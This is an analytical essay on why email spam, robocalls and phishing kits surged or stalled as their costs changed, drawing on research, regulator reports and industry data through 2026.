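This depends on the response rate, though. Howard Carmack, the herbal-stimulant spammer, earned only $36 per million emails. He would have made money if sending them cost $21 and lost money if it cost $260. For sellers like him, what mattered was the cost of repeatedly losing accounts, which may well have fallen between 1996 and 2002. So email was always cheap enough for the best-paying spam, but that hasn't been shown for the rest.

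### What else changed

In a seminar talk with the same title as his paper with Laurie, Clayton (2004) divided spam's history into "ages" according to how spammers sent it. Naive marketing staff came first, followed by spammers with disposable dial-up accounts. Later spammers used other people's badly configured mail servers, then open proxies (computers that pass on traffic for anyone), and finally machines infected with malicious software. Each change made it harder to stop a spammer by closing an account. In June 2004, one blocklist listed 2.6 million open proxies on a typical day.

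Open proxies fit the timing of the surge best. Botnets came a little late, since Laurie and Clayton still described the takeover of home computers as recent in 2004. Two security companies estimated that the MyDoom virus infected between half a million and a million machines in January 2004, when spam was already more than half of email. Botnets probably did more to keep the growth going, and by 2010 they sent 88% of all spam.

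Affiliate programmes also seem to have come too late. They supply the website, the goods and the card payments, and pay spammers a commission. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) says that a decade earlier a spammer might have handled nearly everything, from the emails to customer service. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) dates the programmes' dominance to "at least 2005". Programmes may have existed earlier on a small scale, but the evidence ties them to the growth after 2004. They removed most of the fixed costs for newcomers, who no longer needed a shop, a supplier or a bank.

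The number of people online matters even when each email is profitable, because a spammer needs enough recipients to make a living. Laurie and Clayton estimate that someone who wanted to clear $100 a day at $50 per million had to send 4 million emails daily. With the 513 million email users of late 2003, reaching everyone once would take four months. With 20 million users, the spammer would have to start again with the same people after five days. But growth in users was too slow to explain the surge by itself. Between November 2003 and June 2004, the number of users rose 13% while the number of spam emails rose 47%.

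Address lists are the least documented of these changes. By 2010 a million addresses cost $25 to $50, much more than renting a botnet to email them once, so a list paid off only if the spammer used it many times. Dead addresses caused 53% of Cutwail's delivery errors. *Master of Puppets* (2015) describes research showing that spammers cleaned their lists by having their machines report such errors. No comparable prices exist for 2001, so the part lists played in the surge is a guess.

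Filters may also have added to the surge, because spammers can cheaply send more emails to make up for the blocked ones. This cannot be the main reason, since Pew's respondents were complaining about emails that had reached their inboxes.

### What the method would have predicted

A forecaster in 1996 had no data on how often people responded to spam. One obvious stand-in was the response rate for advertising that people had agreed to receive, which Laurie and Clayton, citing later figures, put at about 1%. With a profit of $10 per sale, that gives a break-even price of $100,000 per million emails, against a cost of at most a few hundred dollars. The forecaster would have predicted a surge at once, or in 1997 after allowing a year for the news to spread, and would have been about five years early. The guessed response rate is more than 300 times too high, but the correct one would have led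 to the same forecast, because it gives a break-even price of $300 per million, which is still above the $260 cost.

In 2001 the same calculation would have given the same answer, but it would have looked discredited, because sending had been profitable for at least five years and spam was still only 7% of email. A forecaster who still used it to predict mass-scale spam within a year would have been right, but with no better reason than in 1996, since the price gave no reason to expect 2002 to differ from 1997. Counts of open proxies and broadband connections might have helped, although it is much easier to pick out those two in hindsight.

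### Charging for email

If spam is a problem because email is too cheap, raising the price of email might solve it. Rao and Reiley estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. A charge that wiped out that income could have prevented about a hundred times as much harm.

In 1992, Dwork and Naor proposed making the sender's computer solve a moderately hard puzzle for every email. An ordinary user would not notice the extra computing time, but it would limit how many emails a spammer could send. In Hashcash, the best-known version, the computer combines the recipient's address and the time with a trial number and runs the result through a hash function, trying new numbers until the output begins with a required number of zeros. The recipient can check the answer with a single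 calculation, and the sender cannot reuse it for anyone else.

To work out how hard the puzzle would need to be, Laurie and Clayton first considered spammers who buy their own computers. Each machine costs about $1 a day to run, and the spammer wants another $1 a day in wages. A harder puzzle would drive some spammers out, and the price of sending could then climb back to $1,000 per million emails, which advertisers would pay if they made at least $33 per sale. At that price, a spammer makes the $2 by sending 2,000 emails a day from each machine, so the puzzle has to take at least 43 seconds to keep a machine from sending more than that.

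They then considered spammers who hijack a million machines and pay nothing for them. The puzzle must limit each machine to 250 emails a day to bring spam down to 1% of legitimate email.

| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack a million |
|---|---|---|
| Emails allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Computing time per email | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Legitimate senders over the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

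Any puzzle hard enough to stop spammers would also have delayed many ordinary people and businesses. The average machine sent only about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, which is well below either limit, but many people sent their email in bursts. The last row reflects this, as it comes from the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider.

The replies all proposed charging some senders more than others. Adam Back, who invented Hashcash, pointed out that the calculation left out schemes that charge only for a first contact between strangers. Laurie's *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004) answered that such schemes might change the calculation but brought many complications. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposed charging only for suspected spam. Goodman and Rounthwaite noted that most messages could be free,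 because the average cost over an account's lifetime only has to exceed the spammer's profit.

Liu made the fullest case, proposing a hard puzzle for new senders and known spammers and an easy one for senders with a clean record. Any sender caught spamming would go back to the hard puzzle for a fixed period. Liu cited a security company's finding that about 30% of email came from internet addresses it had not seen before, and that more than 95% of this email was malicious. Hard puzzles for new senders would therefore mostly affect spammers.

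The scheme is weak against hijacked machines whose owners have a good record, and CircleID objected in 2006 that it still fails on a network full of them. Liu assumes that an infected machine can be identified within minutes, but the 2010 Cutwail records suggest it takes hours, since only 13% of its machines were on a blocklist an hour after coming online, and 46% after three hours. A mail provider that can recognise a spammer well enough to demand more work can also simply refuse the email, which is what providers chose to do. In a later post, *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, Clayton recalls that in 2004 Bill Gates was promising an end to spam within months, once Microsoft's version of the puzzle was widely adopted. That adoption never happened, and spam kept growing for years.

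### Why spam fell after 2010

Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013) put spam at 80–90% of email in the preceding years and reported the first signs of a fall in Kaspersky's data for 2012. Nothing suggests that sending had become more expensive, but the income from each email had fallen, and filters had been reducing it for a decade. Storm's 2008 campaign made about one sale per 12 million emails, roughly 1/370 of the rate Laurie and Clayton thought typical in 2004. Rao and Reiley's figure of $200 million a year also implies a low income per email. Spread over even the 47 billion spam emails a day of 2004, it comes to less than $12 per million, and the merchants kept more than half of that.

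Competition for the same buyers must explain some of this drop, and the early response rates may have come from unusually successful campaigns. But prices in the spammers' own market show that filters hurt them too. Addresses at Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo sold for about half the normal price, probably because those services filtered better. Mail systems accepted only 30% of Cutwail's emails, and many of those must have ended up in junk folders. Filters were already improving while spam was still growing, so they explain the long decline in income better than they explain a turning point around 2011.

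Botnet takedowns have the opposite problem, since their effects were sudden but short. Cutwail relied on the hosting company McColo, which went offline in November 2008, but the botnet reached its peak six months later. Another attempt in 2010 reduced spam for several weeks. That August, Stone-Gross and colleagues got hosting companies to shut down more than 20 of the 30 Cutwail servers they had found. Cutwail's output dropped, but a Symantec article they cite reported no effect on overall spam levels. *Master of Puppets* counts Cutwail among the largest spam botnets until 2012. The operators could rebuild because infected machines sold for a few cents each. Repeated takedowns may have worn them down, but no single one explains a lasting fall.

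Spammers found banks much harder to replace than web addresses. Levchenko and colleagues followed nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010 and bought goods from the sites. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and the Caribbean, handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, software and replica goods in the study. A new web address cost as little as a dollar and took minutes to set up, but a new bank account for card payments took days or weeks. Banks also typically held back about a tenth of a risky merchant's revenue for months, and the merchant could lose that money if the account closed.

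Visa tightened its rules in June 2011, and that November a large software company began filing complaints against the accounts of shops selling pirated software. McCoy and colleagues tracked the effects by placing 676 orders with 40 affiliate programmes over two years. When an account went out of use after a complaint, the programme used the same bank for its next payment 11% of the time, compared with 36% when there had been no complaint.

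Complaints badly hurt the pirated-software trade. In six of 16 cases the researchers could never buy from the programme again after a complaint, and one forum member wrote of the trade that "All OEM affiliate programs have closed". Two programmes survived by dropping the complaining company's products. Pharmacies coped better, and only four of 32 complaints ended in a permanent failure to buy, a slightly lower rate than without complaints. They disguised drug sales as groceries or cosmetics and demanded identity documents to keep out test buyers. These measures also lost them orders, and one spammer complained that only about 10% still went through.

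McCoy and colleagues did not measure spam, so the evidence that closing accounts reduced it is circumstantial. The timing fits, but it also fits the closure of SpamIt, a major pharmacy affiliate programme, in October 2010. Most likely, filters had already made margins thin, and payment problems then removed the remaining profit for many spammers. Some may have moved to other channels, a possibility that Conversable Economist's headline raises.

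Kaspersky's figure of 47% for 2024 is still far above the 2001 level. But the ratio of spam to legitimate email has fallen about ninefold since 2010, so the absolute volume of spam has also fallen unless legitimate email has grown about ninefold.

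## Test case: robocalls

In a robocall, a computer dials the number and plays a recorded or synthetic voice. Unlike emails, phone calls used to be expensive, so there should be a date when calling strangers in bulk became profitable. US long-distance calls cost 25 cents a minute or more around 1970 and about one cent by 2016. The best-documented growth in robocalls came later, in 2018.

### The path of a call and of the money

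*SoK* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2016) describes how the robocall business works. A spammer buys a list of phone numbers, loads it into an autodialer (a program that dials them automatically) and connects the autodialer to a company that sells calls over the internet (VoIP). The VoIP company hands each call to a long-distance carrier, which hands it to the victim's phone company. The spammer uses victims' money to pay the list seller and the VoIP company. The VoIP company then pays the long-distance carrier, which pays the victim's phone company. Hundreds of websites offered millions of numbers for under $100.

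Carriers earn money only when someone answers, and *Scam Robocalls* (Saunders and Frascella, 2022) puts each carrier's income at a fraction of a cent per answered call. It also describes one day's traffic through a small carrier, Articul8, from a complaint by North Carolina's attorney general. Of more than 17 million calls, 4.4 million connected, for an average of 11 seconds. A robocall's recording often asks the listener to press a key, which can connect the call to a live scammer.

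### The price of a call

The FCC, the US phone regulator, states in its *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) that domestic long-distance calls cost 25 to 50 cents a minute fifty years ago. Deregulation lowered prices in the 1990s, and Prasad and colleagues say this led to a dramatic rise in telemarketing, most of it for legitimate goods. That fits the price method, but nobody can work out the lag between the fall in prices and the rise in calls without yearly figures for both over the decade. In 2016 Tu and colleagues found hundreds of VoIP companies selling calls to US numbers at about one cent a minute.

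The cost of a short call fell by more than the price per minute did. Carriers used to round every call up to a whole minute, but some later began charging in six-second units, which cut the cost of an 11-second call to about a fifth at the same rate. The table applies both kinds of billing to Articul8's day of calls.

| Price per minute | Billing | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | whole minutes | 6.5 cents |
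| 1 cent | whole minutes | 0.26 cents |
| 1 cent | six-second units | 0.05 cents |

Saunders and Frascella argue that one successful fraud in half a million calls more than pays for a campaign. Victims of scam calls reported a median loss of $1,200 to the FTC in 2021, which at that success rate comes to 0.24 cents per call. A scammer would have lost heavily at 25 cents a minute, and narrowly at one cent a minute with whole-minute billing. With six-second billing, income would have been more than four times the phone bill. The success rate is illustrative, so the exact break-even price is uncertain.

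The phone bill is also only part of what each attempt costs. Suppose 1% of Articul8's connected calls each took five minutes of a worker's time, at $3 an hour. The workers would cost $11,000 for the day, compared with $8,800 for the calls. The 34 victims would pay $40,800, and if money mules kept half, the gang would make $600 in profit. At one cent a minute, the costs of labour and cashing out can easily matter more than any further fall in the price of calling.

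### The forecasts of phone spam

By 2007, researchers were publishing defences against "spam over internet telephony", or SPIT. In 2010, ADMIN Magazine's *Line Lint* explained that automated calling had existed for years but had not caught on as email spam had, partly because it was illegal in many places and partly because of its cost. A conventional call cost the marketer about 20 cents, while an internet call would cost 0.004 cents, so many experts expected internet phone spam to become a significant problem soon.

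Early predictions that internet calling would bring mass phone spam were right. But Prasad and colleagues note that research before 2012 concentrated on phone equipment connected directly to the public internet, where a spammer would pay for little except bandwidth. Tu and colleagues found that spammers seldom called internet phones because there were too few of them. Spammers instead used the internet to call ordinary phones, and had to pay the carriers along the way. Each attempt cost 0.05 cents, about 13 times the magazine's estimate but still cheap enough for mass spam.

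Complaints to the FTC about illegal calls had reached 22 million by 2014, with about 200,000 a month about robocalls alone. Tu and colleagues attributed a "recent surge" to cheaper calls, better technology and the large number of people reachable by phone. If robocalls were not yet widespread by 2010, they probably became so between then and 2014. A 2007 prediction that phone spam would surge within a year would then have been at least two years early. However, the 2010 article gives prices in euros, so it may describe Europe better than the United States.

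### Growth without a clear fall in price

YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimates the number of US robocalls by extrapolating from calls to its users. The figures up to 2023 come from YouMail's *Historical Robocalls By Time*, and the last two from Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*.

| Year | Robocalls (billions) | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
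| 2016 | 29.1 | |
| 2017 | 30.5 | +5% |
| 2018 | 47.8 | +57% |
| 2019 | 58.5 | +22% |
| 2020 | 45.9 | −22% |
| 2021 | 50.5 | +10% |
| 2022 | 50.4 | 0% |
| 2023 | 55.0 | +9% |
| 2024 | 52.8 | −4% |
| 2025 | 52.5 | −1% |

These totals include calls that people want, such as payment reminders and notifications. Telecompetitor's *Robocalls increase reversing trend* reports that 56% of the robocalls in November 2025 were unwanted.

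Call volume nearly doubled between 2017 and 2019, but it never grew fast enough in that period to meet the doubling rule for take-off. Year-on-year growth peaked at 86% in the last quarter of 2018. The rule puts take-off in the third quarter of 2016, when YouMail counted 2.9 times as many calls as a year before. That date is doubtful, because the series began only in June 2015 and its monthly estimate jumped from 0.7 billion calls in October 2015 to 2.3 billion in January 2016. A change in YouMail's sample or method could explain that jump more easily than a change in callers' behaviour. The complaints suggest that the real take-off came before the series began.

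No known fall in price explains the growth in robocalls in 2018. Tu and colleagues give a 2016 retail price of about one cent, while the FCC's figure of less than a cent is a wholesale price from a December 2020 affidavit. The price may have fallen somewhat between those dates, but in the Articul8 example the phone bill was already only about a fifth of income.

One possible explanation is that people stopped answering. Saunders and Frascella report that 70% of Americans do not answer calls from numbers they don't recognise. Since unanswered calls are free, a scammer whose answer rate halves can dial twice as many numbers for the same phone bill. The number of attempts would then double without leading to any more conversations.

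Spoofing, or faking the caller ID, helps scammers get their calls answered and avoid being blocked. In Prasad and colleagues' 2019–20 decoy data, 28% of calls displayed the same area code as the number they were calling, and 6% also matched its next three digits. But spoofing predates 2018. Congress passed a law against fraudulent spoofing in 2010, and by 2016 some VoIP companies were advertising customisable caller ID.

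Complicit carriers also help. Saunders and Frascella describe one- or two-person VoIP companies, run from home, that reopen under a new name when caught carrying scam calls. The industry group that traces illegal calls identified 270 new VoIP providers in 2023 and 275 in 2024. Comparable figures for 2017 and 2018 would show whether a wave of new carriers came just before the surge.

The evidence for call centres is better, because the pandemic closed many workplaces at once. YouMail's count fell 41% between February and April 2020, although nothing suggests that calls had become more expensive. Prasad found in *Systems and Techniques to Characterize Robocalls* that lockdowns around the world affected calls impersonating the Social Security Administration, which also fell sharply over a Christmas and New Year break. An autodialer can work through a holiday, so the limit was probably the staff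 who take over from the recording. Lockdowns must also have cut wanted calls such as appointment reminders, so scams account for only part of the 41%. Still, the best guess is that the growth of 2018 came from an expansion of call centres, about half of which are abroad in the case of scams that impersonate agencies and companies.

### Why decoy lines show a different trend

The decoy lines in the 2020 study received about 1.5 million calls in 11 months, or one per line every 8.4 days, with no clear trend. YouMail's figures for 2019 are also fairly flat but much higher, at nearly 180 calls per person, about four times as many as a decoy line would receive in a year.

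The trends also differ over a longer period. In their later study, Prasad and colleagues used decoy data from April 2019 to May 2024 and found that calls had fallen by 25–50%. YouMail's total fell by only 7% between the first and last 12 months of that period.

Wanted calls may explain much of the difference, since decoy lines don't get reminders from doctors or banks. If 60% of YouMail's calls were unwanted in the first year and these then fell by 25%, a 20% rise in wanted calls would have limited the overall fall to 7%.

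The choice of numbers may also matter. The researchers never advertised theirs, but ordinary people give their numbers to shops and websites, and those numbers can end up on lists for sale. If scammers switched from random dialling to bought lists, decoy lines would receive fewer calls while real people received as many as before. YouMail's sample of app users may be biased in the opposite direction.

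Complaints to the FCC about automated or prerecorded calls and junk faxes fell 28% between 2021 and 2024, which is closer to the decoy data, although some people may have tired of complaining. Unwanted calls have therefore probably fallen more than YouMail's total suggests.

### Call authentication and the TRACED Act

The TRACED Act, which Congress passed in December 2019, led to rules requiring phone companies to adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a system for checking caller ID. The company where a call starts adds a digital signature with one of three grades. The top grade means the company knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. The middle grade means it knows only the customer, and the lowest means it can confirm neither. The receiving company uses the grade to help decide whether to connect, label or block the call. Large companies had to comply by June 2021, and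 most smaller ones by 2022 or 2023.

Scammers adapted by using genuine numbers. About 60% of calls to the decoy lines had signatures in November 2021, and 80% did in May 2024. In 2024, 51% had the top grade. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) estimates that about 45% of all US call traffic has it. A top-grade signature is therefore almost no help in telling whether a call is spam.

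The system may still have reduced spoofing. Complaints to the FCC about false caller ID fell 49% between 2021 and 2024, nearly twice as much as complaints about sales calls to people on the Do Not Call list did. But scammers can rent large blocks of real numbers and use a different one for each call, which raises the price per attempt, though evidently not enough to stop them.

Total calls also did not fall when the system came in. The Congressional Research Service reports that the system has been credited with an 11% drop in spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls from 2021 to 2022, but YouMail's total hardly changed. Commsrisk's *November Statistics Confirm Upward Trend for US Robocalls* reported that November 2022 had more robocalls than any other month since the FCC made the system mandatory.

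The TRACED Act also required the FCC to appoint an industry group to trace illegal calls back through each carrier. Prasad and colleagues studied 31 enforcement actions that relied on such traces. The campaigns involved made 5.5% of the calls to decoy lines that the researchers could assign to a campaign, and about 99% of them stopped. But the decoy lines had picked up these campaigns an average of 387 days before the first call in the enforcement files. One campaign, which threatened to cut off people's electricity, spread its calls over ten carriers so that losing one would not stop it.

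Fines add little to the expected cost of a call. The FCC told Congress that neither it nor the Attorney General collected any for robocalls in 2024. The Congressional Research Service says the Justice Department recovered $9.9 million from one caller that year, though that figure may be a court judgment the caller had not yet paid. The department actively pursued payment in two of nine cases that the FCC referred to it between January 2018 and November 2023.

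Regulators have since put more pressure on carriers. In August 2025 the FCC removed nearly 1,400 of them from a database of approved companies, which required other carriers to refuse their calls. Robocalls reached a multi-year low that October, but they had been falling since the spring, so the removals cannot have caused all of the decline. In *Fed up with robocalls?*, Phillips (2026) reports that the FCC voted on 19 November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecom companies from obtaining US phone numbers directly.

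### The plateau and the arrival of AI voices

YouMail's count of US robocalls stayed between 50 and 55 billion a year from 2021 to 2025 and has since fallen a little. The monthly count was just over 3.8 billion in February 2026, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 3.8 Billion Robocalls in February* (2026), and just over 4.1 billion in May. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) puts the total for the 12 months to June at 48.7 billion, the lowest 12-month figure since November 2022.

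Some of the abuse has moved to text messages, which STIR/SHAKEN does not cover. The Congressional Research Service reports that automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023. Many of these texts are legitimate, but robotexts were the most common way impostor scammers contacted people in 2025. A forecaster who counted only calls would have missed this growth.

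Cheap AI voices became available during the plateau. Before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, Steve Kramer paid someone $150 for a recording that imitated President Biden's voice and used it in robocalls discouraging people from voting. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. YouMail's robocall total fell 4% in 2024 and did not rise in 2025, so cheap voices did not produce a surge in calls.

The price method gives no reason to expect cheaper recordings to cause a surge in robocalls. If a $150 recording were played on as many calls as Articul8 carried in a day, it would cost less than a thousandth of a cent per call. Scammers could already record a message once and play it millions of times, so a cheaper recording hardly changes the price per attempt. The expensive part is paying workers to talk to people after the recording, and AI agents that hold the whole conversation could reduce that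 cost.

Harm could also have risen while the number of calls stayed flat, because AI may have raised the share of calls that succeed. Scammers could also replace workers with software, make the same number of calls and keep the savings.

Some calls seem to have become more sophisticated. Prasad and colleagues found that more campaigns now wait for the listener to respond before continuing, and they expect AI to speed up this change. In 2024, decoy lines that talked back collected 2,325 callback numbers, compared with 247 for lines that only said "Hello", though the lines that talked back also received nearly three times as many calls.

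Reported fraud losses rose from 2022 to 2023 even as calls to the decoy lines declined, but those losses include fraud that did not involve a phone call. WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026) puts the average loss to scam calls at $3,973 in the first half of 2026. This average is not comparable to the 2021 figure of $1,200, which is a median. To find out whether AI has made calls more effective, researchers would need to know how many answered calls lead to a payment, and which of those calls used AI.

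## Test case: phishing kits

Phishing kits let criminals put up a fake login or payment page without knowing how to build one, and the page records whatever visitors type into it. Some kits were free by 2008, so phishing should have surged soon afterwards if the price of kits had been holding it back.

### From free files to rented services

Early kits were files that criminals sold or passed around. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) mentions a phisher who, according to a 2006 newspaper story, had bought the necessary software for $60. For *There is No Free Phish*, Cova, Kruegel and Vigna collected 503 distinct working kits over two months from April 2008. They downloaded 353 from sites that gave kits away and found nearly all the rest on live phishing sites, where phishers had forgotten to delete the files.

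Hidden code sent kit authors a copy of the stolen data in 129 of the 353 giveaway kits and in 61 of the 150 others. In 20 of those 61, the address that received the copy also appeared in kits from the giveaway sites, so users had probably not noticed it. If an author emptied half the accounts before the user did, the free kit would cost the user half the income.

Later sellers rented out a service instead. LabHost, set up in 2021, gave subscribers a choice of fake pages, a tool for sending text messages, and technical support. Some services may be older, since *Interpol Dismantles SniperDz Phishing-as-a-Service Platform* (Poireault, 2026) describes SniperDz as a decade-old operation.

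Lighthouse, a Chinese-language service that Google sued in November 2025, shows how much a phishing service can include. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that, according to Google's complaint, Lighthouse offered over 600 templates imitating more than 400 organisations. Separate groups supplied the software, lists of targets, bulk text messages and ways to turn stolen cards into money. heise online's *Google sues phishing cartel* adds that Lighthouse helped customers register web addresses and warned them when browsers began to block a site.

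The recent prices in the table come from Cybersecurity Help (2024) for LabHost, Cloudflare (2026) for Tycoon 2FA, and Enterprise Times for RaccoonO365. Those for simple kits come from TechRadar's *$25 software kits to steal your personal details are freely on sale*, and those for EvilTokens come from Greig's *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (2026).

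| Period | Kit | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Software in the newspaper story | $60 |
| 2008 | Kits from giveaway sites | Free, often with hidden copying |
| 2021–24 | LabHost | $179 to $300 a month |
| From 2023 | Tycoon 2FA | From about $120 |
| 2024–25 | RaccoonO365 | About $330 to $999 |
| 2025 | Simple kits | Under $25 |
| 2026 | EvilTokens | $1,500 to join, then $500 a month |

The later products do much more than the early ones, so these prices don't form a cost curve. The simple kits come closest to performing a fixed task, and their price has stayed between zero and a few dozen dollars for almost twenty years.

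The kit is also a small part of what phishing costs. LabHost received $1,173,000 from about 2,000 users, who created more than 40,000 sites and stole 480,000 card numbers, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Law enforcement infiltrates fraud platform used by thousands of criminals worldwide*. That comes to $29 per site and $2.44 per card number. TechSpot reports Google's claim that scams using Lighthouse took more than $1 billion from about a million victims, or roughly $1,000 each. A gang that kept a third of one such loss could pay for a month of LabHost's most expensive plan.

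### How much phishing there is

The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, counts the phishing sites that its members and the public report. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives 425,808 for June 2026, the highest monthly count since April 2023. APWG (2026) puts the 2025 total at 3.8 million, but the quarterly figures, including the one in *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2025*, add up to 3.88 million.

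| Period | Phishing sites reported | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 597,789 | 598,000 |
| 2024 | 3.76 million | 313,000 |
| 2025 | 3.88 million | 323,000 |
| January–March 2026 | 971,181 | 324,000 |
| April–June 2026 | 1,069,681 | 357,000 |

There was no take-off in 2025 or the first half of 2026 by the doubling rule. The figures for the first two quarters of 2026 were 3% and 5% below those for the same quarters of 2025, and the monthly average in 2024 was about half the figure for April 2023.

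Most of the growth must have come earlier. Herley and Florêncio cite a study by Moore and Clayton that found about 9,300 phishing sites in a year, excluding those of one gang with roughly half the market. Doubling that number to account for the gang gives only about 1/200 of APWG's count for 2025. But growth of 34% a year would produce a 200-fold rise in 18 years without volume ever doubling within 12 months. We therefore can't tell from these two figures whether phishing took off suddenly, or when.

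Differences in counting make the comparison rougher still. APWG now counts a site once even if thousands of links lead to it, while Moore and Clayton used their own feed and left out the large gang. APWG also depends on people being able to report, and some email systems treat forwarded phishing emails as harmful and block users from sending them to it. Its count of email campaigns dropped from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then recovered to 83,951 in the second quarter. The number of sites rose by about a tenth over each interval.

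APWG counts each phishing site as one "attack", however many attempts are made with it. Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, or around 8,500 for every site APWG counted. If browsers block sites faster, phishers need more sites to make the same number of attempts, so APWG's count rises.

Some attempts involve no message. Ford Merrill, a security researcher, told Krebs on Security that many Lighthouse customers now advertise fake shops on Google and Meta. These shops last longer than ordinary phishing sites because they take longer to attract fraud reports. One shop can therefore replace several short-lived sites, which would lower the site count even if the number of victims stayed the same.

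### The argument that easy entry keeps phishers poor

Herley and Florêncio compare phishing to fishing in waters open to everyone. There is a limited pool of money that phishers can steal, and it refills slowly as new people and new deposits come online:

change in the pool = natural growth − *m* × amount stolen

The multiplier *m* is at least 1 because a victim who loses a dollar may guard the rest more carefully. Phishers can keep stealing the same amount each year only if the pool stays the same size. More phishing leaves a smaller pool, so the amount they can steal year after year rises with effort at first, then peaks and falls.

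A single gang in control of all phishing would stop expanding at or before the peak. Independent phishers keep joining as long as an hour of phishing earns more than it costs, and the main cost is what they could have earned elsewhere. In the invented example below, phishers earn an average of $20 an hour when hardly anyone is phishing, and $2 less for every 1,000 hours they work in total each week.

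| Cost of an hour | Hours worked per week | Total stolen per week |
|---|---|---|
| $14 | 3,000 | $42,000 |
| $8 | 6,000 | $48,000 |
| $4 | 8,000 | $32,000 |
| $2 | 9,000 | $18,000 |

In every row, the average phisher only breaks even. When a better tool cuts the cost of an hour of phishing from $8 to $4, phishers work a third more hours and steal a third less in total. Herley and Florêncio therefore saw rising phishing volume as a sign of failure and thought total losses were probably falling.

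Takings peak at 5,000 hours a week, when an hour earns $10. If an hour costs more than that, cheaper tools raise both volume and losses, as when the cost falls from $14 to $8. Herley and Florêncio rule this case out unless something keeps newcomers away or phishing is not viable. But in the first row, phishers work 3,000 hours a week and cover their costs, so high costs alone can produce this case. Their better argument is that 66% of people in one survey had already received phishing emails, which leaves few new targets.

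They also answer the objection that nobody would keep phishing for so little. Individuals may give up quickly, but stories of easy money bring in replacements, and experienced phishers can earn more by selling services to beginners than by phishing. Free kits that secretly copy the stolen data to their makers fit this explanation. So does the average of nearly $590 that LabHost's users paid, which was enough for only two or three months on most of its plans. But some of those users may have joined shortly before the police closed it.

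Herley and Florêncio estimated that 0.37% of web users typed a password into a phishing site each year and that half of those had their accounts compromised. With 165 million American users and $200 lost per victim, that comes to $61 million a year, about a fiftieth of what a survey by the research company Gartner implied. They used the survey's median loss of $200 because a few exaggerated answers could have inflated its mean of $886. But an estimate based on the median omits most of the losses if a few victims really do lose a great deal. With the mean, their estimate would be $270 million.

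Later losses are much higher. If the $1 billion from Lighthouse scams was spread over five years and only half of it came from Americans, users of that one kit would still have taken $100 million a year from Americans. The $1 billion figure comes from a company suing the operators, so it may be too high. The FBI's total of reported losses from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier, was more than $3 billion in 2025. Many of those scams never use a fake login page, but criminals often run them from accounts they have phished.

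Total losses have therefore probably risen since 2008, contrary to what Herley and Florêncio expected. Their mechanism could still be right if the pool of money has grown faster than phishers have drained it. More likely, cheap kits never made entry as easy as Herley and Florêncio assumed. A beginner can rent a page for $120 but still has to turn stolen details into money, and few people can do that. High costs outside the kit would put phishing in the part of the table where a cheaper tool increases both volume and losses.

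### What sign-in codes did to the price

Many banks and employers now use two-factor authentication (2FA), which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a one-time code sent to the user's phone. A stolen password is then useless on its own, so 2FA lowers a simple kit's conversion rate without changing its price. Sellers responded with kits that can get past these codes, including Tycoon 2FA, which has been on sale since August 2023.

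The invented figures below show why phishers would pay for such a kit. Each kit collects 50 passwords a month, and 45 of the accounts also require a code.

| Kit | Price per month | Accounts opened | Price per account opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | $25 | 5 | $5 |
| Gets past codes | $500 | 50 | $10 |

The expensive kit costs twice as much per account, but it earns more in total whenever an account is worth more than about $11. At $100 per account, its user makes $4,500 a month, compared with $475 from the simple kit. A forecaster who tracked only the cheapest kit would see its $25 price but miss that it could no longer break into most of the accounts.

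Real prices are consistent with this. The cheapest Tycoon 2FA plan cost about five times as much as a simple kit, and the first month of EvilTokens cost 80 times as much. But these services included more than a way past the codes, so the codes account for only part of the price difference.

Fees per stolen password are higher too. Microsoft traced at least $100,000 in payments to RaccoonO365, whose kits could get past sign-in codes and had stolen at least 5,000 passwords. That is about $20 per password. LabHost's users paid little more than $1 for each of the more than one million passwords they stole. Both of Microsoft's figures are minimums, and a company account may be worth more than a personal one, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much sign-in codes added to the fees.

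Codes also brought back some of the labour that kits had removed. They usually expire within minutes, so Lighthouse gangs need someone on duty when a victim responds. Lighthouse belongs to a group of services that boasted of more than 300 "front desk staff" worldwide, mainly to support its fraud and cash-out. Like the conversations in an advance-fee scam, this work is needed only when someone responds, so it limits how many victims a gang can handle at once but hardly limits how many messages it can send.

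### What happened after takedowns

Police and companies have closed or disrupted at least seven large phishing services since 2024. LabHost was the first, in April 2024, when police arrested 37 suspects and sent warnings to 800 users. The number of phishing sites was 3% higher in 2025 than in 2024, but LabHost was too small for its closure to show up in that count, since all the sites its users ever made come to about 1% of one year's total.

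Microsoft seized 338 websites tied to the RaccoonO365 phishing kit in September 2025. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2025* shows a 13% drop in phishing sites that month, but it also shows an 18% drop in August, so the September drop could have happened without the seizure.

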